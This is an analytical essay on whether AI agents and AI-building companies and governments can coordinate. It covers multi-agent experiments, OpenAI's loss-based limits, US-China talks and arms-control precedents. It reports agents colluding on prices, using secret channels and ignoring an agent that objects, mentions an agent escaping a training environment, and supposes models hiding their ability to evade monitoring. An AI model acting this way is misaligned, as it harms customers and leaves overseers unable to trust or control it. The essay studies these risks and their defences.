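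Being alike helps agents coordinate only when they need to make the same choice. In one of Anthropic's experiments, agents sharing a computer system all flooded it with requests to get their own jobs done. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. Promises may not help much either. *CooperBench* (2026), a study of coding agents working in teams, reports that agents broke their commitments even when they communicated well.

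Agents can also cooperate too well. Anthropic put between three and eight agents in a simulated market and told each to maximise its own profit. Given a private channel, they had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any channel, they still matched each other's public prices to the penny. This is mildly encouraging for peace, since rival agents found a deal that suited them all, but they did so at their customers' expense. If the AI systems of two hostile governments became as good at reaching agreement, the governments would need to be sure that those agreements didn't harm them.

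In *Colosseum*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) looked for collusion among agents with a shared objective, such as assigning software tasks or transferring hospital patients. They gave two agents in each group a secret channel and checked whether the pair's advantage over the other agents was larger than in groups without one. With no instruction to collude, the advantage rose for 11 of 19 models. This is weak evidence by itself, because about half the models would show a rise by chance if the channel made no difference. When the researchers told the pair to maximise its own reward, the advantage rose for 15 of 19 models, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

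Großmann cites this study as showing that private communication can reduce a group's performance, but performance suffered mainly when the researchers had asked the agents to collude. Nakamura and colleagues also found that monitoring the secret channel or checking agents' claims against shared records significantly reduced collusion. Governments could use similar methods to verify a treaty, if they were willing to share the records.

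*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single Claude agents with teams built from the same model. Anthropic trains these models to follow a published constitution. Ten of the twelve tasks asked for business advice in situations where real companies had got into trouble with regulators, and the other two were software tasks. With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams served the business goal better but followed the constitution less closely. People who rated 74 of the business proposals without knowing who had written them gave the teams an average ethics score of 0.38 out of 1, compared with 0.72 for the single agents.

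The records suggest this happened because managers split the work into narrow tasks, and agents doing the financial projections or web searches didn't consider ethics. When an agent did object, the others ignored its emails and then stopped writing to it. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* makes the general point that a group may lack a safety property its members have.

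Better models reduced the ethics penalty for working in a team, but not on every task. With Claude Opus 4.5, the penalty fell from 0.48 to 0.05 on the business tasks and from 0.15 to 0.01 on a task about treating sepsis, but stayed at 0.14 on a task about recommending news articles. The GPT models that Shen and colleagues tested showed no consistent penalty.

The agents in each team all worked for the same client, so this study doesn't test whether AI systems with different principals would fight. It is still relevant because a government's military AI would probably be a large team too. If the agents that plan an attack can stop writing to the one that objects, testing each agent alone will make the government's AI look more cautious than it is.

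### An experiment that would settle more

None of these studies established that its agents were aligned before they interacted. In the nuclear games, it is hard to say what alignment would mean, because the simulated leaders had no principals whose wishes anyone could check. The models may have escalated because an agent faithfully serving those leaders would have done so, or because they had poor judgement.

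In a better experiment, AI agents would act for human volunteers, who would play rival leaders for money and say in advance which deals, risks and threats they would accept. Researchers would first test each agent alone on decisions it might face, including when to stop and ask its volunteer, and keep only the agents whose choices their volunteers almost always approved. Pairs of these agents, using models from different developers, would then bargain over a prize, and fighting would cost each side 10% of the prize's value.

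| Version of the game | What the theory predicts |
|---|---|
| Each side has a 50% chance of winning, and both know it | No reason to fight |
| One side's chance will rise to 60% | No reason to fight, because the shift is smaller than the combined cost |
| One side's chance will rise to 80% | A patient declining side strikes first |
| The same, but the agents can sign an enforceable contract | A deal |
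| One side's chance is secretly either 50% or 80%, with a 30% chance that it is 80% | War in about 30% of games, if the other side makes a single offer |
| The same, but a trusted inspector can reveal the true figure | A deal |

If the agents fought mainly in the third and fifth versions, and stopped when they had contracts or inspectors, this would be good evidence that bargaining between aligned systems can still fail and that better alignment alone wouldn't prevent it. If they fought often in the first two versions, the cause would be poor bargaining or misalignment that the earlier tests had missed. If they didn't fight in any version, they would have found a way to trust each other that the theory doesn't account for, and researchers would want to know whether the agents' principals approved of it.

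The volunteers should also play the same games without AI, since people don't always bargain as the theory predicts. Agents that fought less often than the people they represent would be an improvement, even if they sometimes fought. Small sums of money can't reproduce a government's fear for its survival, so researchers should repeat the games with larger stakes and see whether the agents become more willing to strike first.

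## Whether companies and governments can agree on limits

In theory, an enforceable contract or a trusted inspector would stop many rivals from fighting. By early December 2026, the companies and governments building advanced AI had neither, but several had begun asking for something similar.

### What OpenAI proposed

On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they credit competition with driving progress and helping to prevent a concentration of power, but they think every leading company should be willing to give up superintelligence rather than surrender human control. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods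 and human abilities improved, and that a company would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each one.

A company can easily say that it would accept a limit if everyone else did, so OpenAI's behaviour in September is better evidence than such statements. After an AI agent escaped from a training environment, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models, which Altman and Brockman said came "at a real competitive cost". Anthropic's pause in general releases, announced the same day as the proposal, is similar evidence. However, OpenAI acted after an accident, when it had its own reasons to stop and look for the fault.

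Altman and Brockman's proposal leaves out the parts that would make an agreement enforceable: where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it, and what would happen to a company that didn't.

When seven companies made voluntary safety commitments to the Biden administration in 2023, the reporters O'Brien and Miller pointed out that nobody had specified who would audit the companies or hold them accountable. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026, is more specific. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its four layers: internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor, and a board committee that receives reports from all three. But the accord creates no legal requirements. President Trump called it "morally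 binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

The accord also sets no limit on capability, so all six companies could follow it and still race as fast as they liked. It may still be useful, because the companies agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and Altman has suggested that they discuss OpenAI's yardstick as part of that work.

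### The yardstick

That yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next fragment of a text it hasn't seen. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is as unsure, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely fragments. Researchers usually report the logarithm, called the loss:

loss = ln(perplexity)

OpenAI measures this loss on its own unpublished code after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) reports that the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and that OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems once it reached about 0.76, which is a fall in perplexity from about 2.7 to 2.1. Because small differences in loss can accompany large differences in ability, companies could have a serious dispute over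 a few hundredths.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed the measure on 22 November. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan praised Pachocki for sharing data that companies usually keep secret, published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to collaborate on shared measures. He agreed that loss is an excellent research tool, since it can help forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

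Loss doesn't measure what a model learns in reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards successful outputs. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives some of Kaplan's figures, which compare the loss of OpenAI's models with their scores on a capability index that Anthropic uses.

| Model | Loss (lower is better) | Capability index (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
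| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A rule against going below 0.89 would have banned GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was considerably more capable.

Companies can also shift the number by changing how they set up the training or format the test. A limit on loss alone would encourage them to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks "may be a more dangerous path". One plausible reason is that a model rewarded for results may learn to pursue them too single-mindedly, as the models in Anthropic's 2026 incidents did.

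Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomes the measure but notes that companies divide text into fragments differently and train on different data, so their scores are hard to compare. Companies could make the scores easier to compare by reporting the loss per character, and an outside body could test every model on the same secret text, but the scores would still leave out the effects of reinforcement learning.

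Pachocki and Kaplan agree more than their exchange might suggest, because Pachocki never proposed relying on loss alone. Kaplan wants to combine several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These are closer than loss to what people worry about, but a model that recognises a test could hide its ability to evade monitoring, and its developer would have little reason to look hard for it.

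### How a bad yardstick can break a good agreement

A company might exploit a loophole in the measure used to set limits. Even if nobody cheats, the measure can cause an agreement to fail, because companies that would gladly hold back together may stop trusting each other's scores.

Suppose two companies both prefer restraint. Each gets 4 if both hold back, 3 if it races while the other holds back, 2 if both race, and 0 if it holds back while the other races. If p is the chance that the other company is really holding back, then:

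value of holding back = 4p

value of racing = 3p + 2 × (1 − p) = 2 + p

A company does better by holding back only if the chance that its rival is also holding back is above two thirds. If a good score on a sound test means a 90% chance that the rival is holding back, holding back is worth 3.6 and racing 2.9, so both companies hold back. If the test is easy to game and a good score means only a 60% chance, holding back is worth 2.4 and racing 2.6. Both companies then race and end up with 2 each, although each would have had 4 if they had trusted each other and held back.

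This is a coordination failure in the strict sense, and the companies' good intentions don't prevent it. Conditional promises, such as those in Anthropic's revised scaling policy, have the same problem because they depend on evidence about what competitors have built.

Companies may not have long to improve the test. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has since fallen at a rate of about 0.156 a year. At the new rate, a limit 0.15 below the current loss is less than a year away, rather than nearly seven years away at the old rate.

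### What Washington and Beijing wrote down

Even a sound agreement between American companies would not bind Chinese ones. Only an agreement between the two governments could bind both, and so far they have put very little in writing.

| Meeting | In writing from both governments | In officials' remarks |
|---|---|---|
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI, and a communication channel for AI incidents | Plans for the incident channel, announced before the summit |
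| Shenzhen, November 2026 | No text on the military understanding | Humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and some "joint guardrails" are needed |

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both September texts, which are nearly identical. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House announced the two sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers. The Chinese text calls it "AI" throughout the passage on the dialogue and the channel. This small difference is a good reason to be careful with either government's summary of what the other has accepted.

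Berkowitz also points out that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. In *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (2026), Kelly, Mishra and Murphy note that the summit ended without a formal agreement on AI.

The account of the understanding on military AI comes from Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, who described it in a television interview on 20 November, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks mentioned it. Neither government has explained how it would work, as Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Human involvement could mean that an officer chooses each target, or that an officer has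 ten seconds to cancel an attack that an AI has planned. Trump gave no details of the joint guardrails either. China's account of the talks included the aim of keeping AI "always under human control", but this is too general to check.

The incident channel could still prevent some disasters. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power station by accident, a quick and credible explanation might stop China from treating it as an attack. Unexplained accidents led to two of the three all-out wars in Payne's simulated crises. But the channel doesn't help when a rival is about to become much stronger, because the rival can't use it to prove that it will keep its promises.

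Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that states are already legally obliged to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. They base this on the right to life and on the precautionary principle, which holds that uncertainty about a serious and irreversible danger is no excuse for failing to prevent it. They also note that the first binding international treaty on AI, which the Council of Europe adopted in 2024, doesn't specifically address existential risk. Even if they are right about the law, governments will have the same reasons to race if nobody enforces the duty.

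### How much risk officials would accept

A recent survey gives some reason to doubt that governments are refusing limits because their officials consider the race worth the danger. Between 30 April and 15 July 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, questioned 111 national security professionals, including former senior officials and retired officers. According to its report, *AI and the Future of National Security*, 40% saw at least a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing at least 10 million people by 2050.

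The survey also asked what level of risk respondents would accept to maintain US leadership in AI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports that 61% of those who answered both questions put the actual risk at or above their own limit. That figure includes someone who would accept 1% and expects 2%, as well as someone who would accept 10% and expects 15%.

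If Chinese officials feel the same way, both countries are in a race that most of their experts would like to end, which is a coordination failure. But the survey didn't cover what respondents would do if China refused to stop. A person can find the risk unacceptable and still think that letting China win would be worse. "At or above" also includes people who are exactly at their limit and may be willing to continue.

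The sample probably leans towards people who are worried about AI. The Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, supported the survey, and 93% of respondents had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. But the survey closed before the cybersecurity incidents that became public over the summer, and those incidents might have made respondents more worried. Ten million deaths is little more than 0.1% of the world's population, so the answers concern a much smaller disaster than an existential catastrophe.

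Of the 42 experts who answered questions about nuclear weapons, 72% supported confidence-building measures for AI, such as exchanging information about its use in nuclear command systems, and 59% supported using AI to help verify treaties. They also agreed that nobody yet has robust ways to verify how AI is used in those systems.

### Laws that build the tools

American states have gone further than the federal government in making rules binding. The table draws on two 2026 articles, *New York RAISE Act* by The Paypers and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

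| Law | What it requires of large AI developers | What it could contribute to an international agreement |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers | Insiders who can safely report a violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027 | Published safety frameworks, reports of critical incidents within 72 hours | Practice in deciding which incidents to report, and in reporting them fast |
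| Illinois's SB 315, in force from the start of 2027 | Independent audits every year from 2028 | Auditors who know how to examine a leading developer |

None of these laws can make a company in China slow down. They also don't limit how capable an AI system can be, so they wouldn't end a race between American companies. The penalties are small too. New York's publishing and reporting rules apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the maximum fine of $1 million for a first violation is at most 0.2% of a covered developer's annual revenue.

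But an international agreement would need a shared idea of what counts as an incident and people who can inspect developers, and these laws would help produce both. In May, the federal government also announced agreements to evaluate new models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before their release (CGTN, 2026). In August, the leading companies accepted a wider voluntary framework for government review, but *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the public can't see it. Secrecy may protect commercial information, but a foreign government has little reason to trust a review whose rules it can't read.

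A dispute in October showed how hard it is to agree on binding rules even within one country. Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic's bill would not have required evaluators to have a licence, and the government could have blocked a model only by convincing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic called that wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

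A single national standard could be easier to negotiate with China than a collection of state laws. But a standard that requires proof of imminent catastrophe would be a poor basis for an agreement, because a limit has to apply before anyone can prove that the next model is dangerous. The dispute also suggests that a company can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still disagree with its allies about who should be able to make the company stop.

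### Two arms-control treaties

Governments have faced similar problems with weapons. In 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. All three kept to the ban, apart from some underground tests that leaked radioactive material across borders. The Soviet Union also helped to negotiate the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, but then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme until it employed tens of thousands of people.

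| | Partial Test Ban Treaty (1963) | Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | A limit on AI capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Other countries could detect banned tests from far away | No inspectors, and work that looks like ordinary medical research | Large data centres are visible, but what they train is not |
| Parties | Three at first, all the leading nuclear powers | Dozens at first, now more than 180 | Two main governments and perhaps a dozen companies |
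| Gain from cheating | Small, because underground tests were still legal | A secret arsenal with no equivalent on the other side | Possibly a decisive lead |
| Result | Held | The Soviet Union broke it for about two decades | |

Verification seems to explain most of the difference. The three nuclear powers had discussed banning underground tests too, but couldn't agree on how many inspections to allow, so they banned only the tests they could detect without inspections. The Soviet biological programme was harder to detect. In 1979, anthrax from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Other countries learned the scale of the programme only after a scientist defected in 1989, and President Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992. This is a good argument for laws that protect whistleblowers, although a government running a secret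 programme would not obey them.

Suspicion was also partly to blame. The United States had given up its biological weapons before the convention existed. Ken Alibek, who helped to run the Soviet programme, recalls in the memoir *Biohazard* that he and his colleagues thought the Americans were just better at hiding theirs. The Americans were telling the truth, but without inspectors they could not reassure the Soviets.

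The number of parties seems less important. France and China refused to join the test ban and continued to test in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively, but the three original members were still able to keep to it because both countries were far behind them. The best Chinese AI models are only months behind the American ones, so an AI agreement without China would be much harder to sustain.

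A limit on computing power would be closer to the test ban, because satellites can find large data centres and electricity records can indicate how much computing power they use. A limit on capability would be closer to the Biological Weapons Convention. But computing power is a poor guide to capability. Mowshowitz quotes someone at METR who thinks much of the recent acceleration in AI research comes from using computing power more efficiently rather than using more of it.

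The test ban held partly because it restricted so little. The United States and the Soviet Union moved their tests underground and kept developing new warheads for decades. Similarly, companies could all comply with a limit on pretraining loss and still continue the race by moving their efforts to reinforcement learning.

Two treaties are too few to show how often such agreements fail, and the stakes with AI could be much higher than in either. Higher stakes would give governments more reason to cheat, but also more reason to accept inspections they once refused.

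### What the record implies

Alexander's 40% chance that the United States and China will agree to a well-designed pause looks a little optimistic if superintelligence is only a year or two away. Neither government has accepted a limit on capability, and nobody has a test that rivals would trust. The figure is more reasonable if the two governments have a decade. In three months of 2026, two leading companies paused some of their work, six signed an accord, and the two governments set up a channel for incidents. None of these steps would have been easy to predict a year earlier.

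A missing agreement isn't always a coordination failure, though, because some of the parties might have refused any binding limit:

chance of coordination failure = chance of no working agreement × chance that all the necessary parties would have accepted one

If there is a 70% chance of no working agreement in time, and a 75% chance in those cases that every necessary party would have accepted one, the chance of coordination failure is about 53%. The 70% seems defensible given the record so far. The 75% is much less certain, because companies and governments have mostly said what they would accept without having to accept it. If the second figure were 40%, the chance of coordination failure would be only 28%, and much of the remaining danger would come from parties that preferred to race.

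The first agreed limit will therefore be informative. If companies set it well above anything they plan to build, it will show only that they can agree to what they already intended to do. If a company reaches the limit, stops, and does not resume while a rival is close behind, coordination failure will look much less likely. It would also help if an outside evaluator tested several companies' models on the same secret text, or if the US and Chinese governments published a list of reportable incidents and then used the channel to report a real one.

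The chance of failure would rise if a company exceeded its own limit and faced no consequences, or if the two governments dropped their dialogue during a dispute over chips or Taiwan. It would probably rise the most if a large secret training project were discovered, because even a government that had kept its promises would then have reason to doubt that its rivals were keeping theirs.
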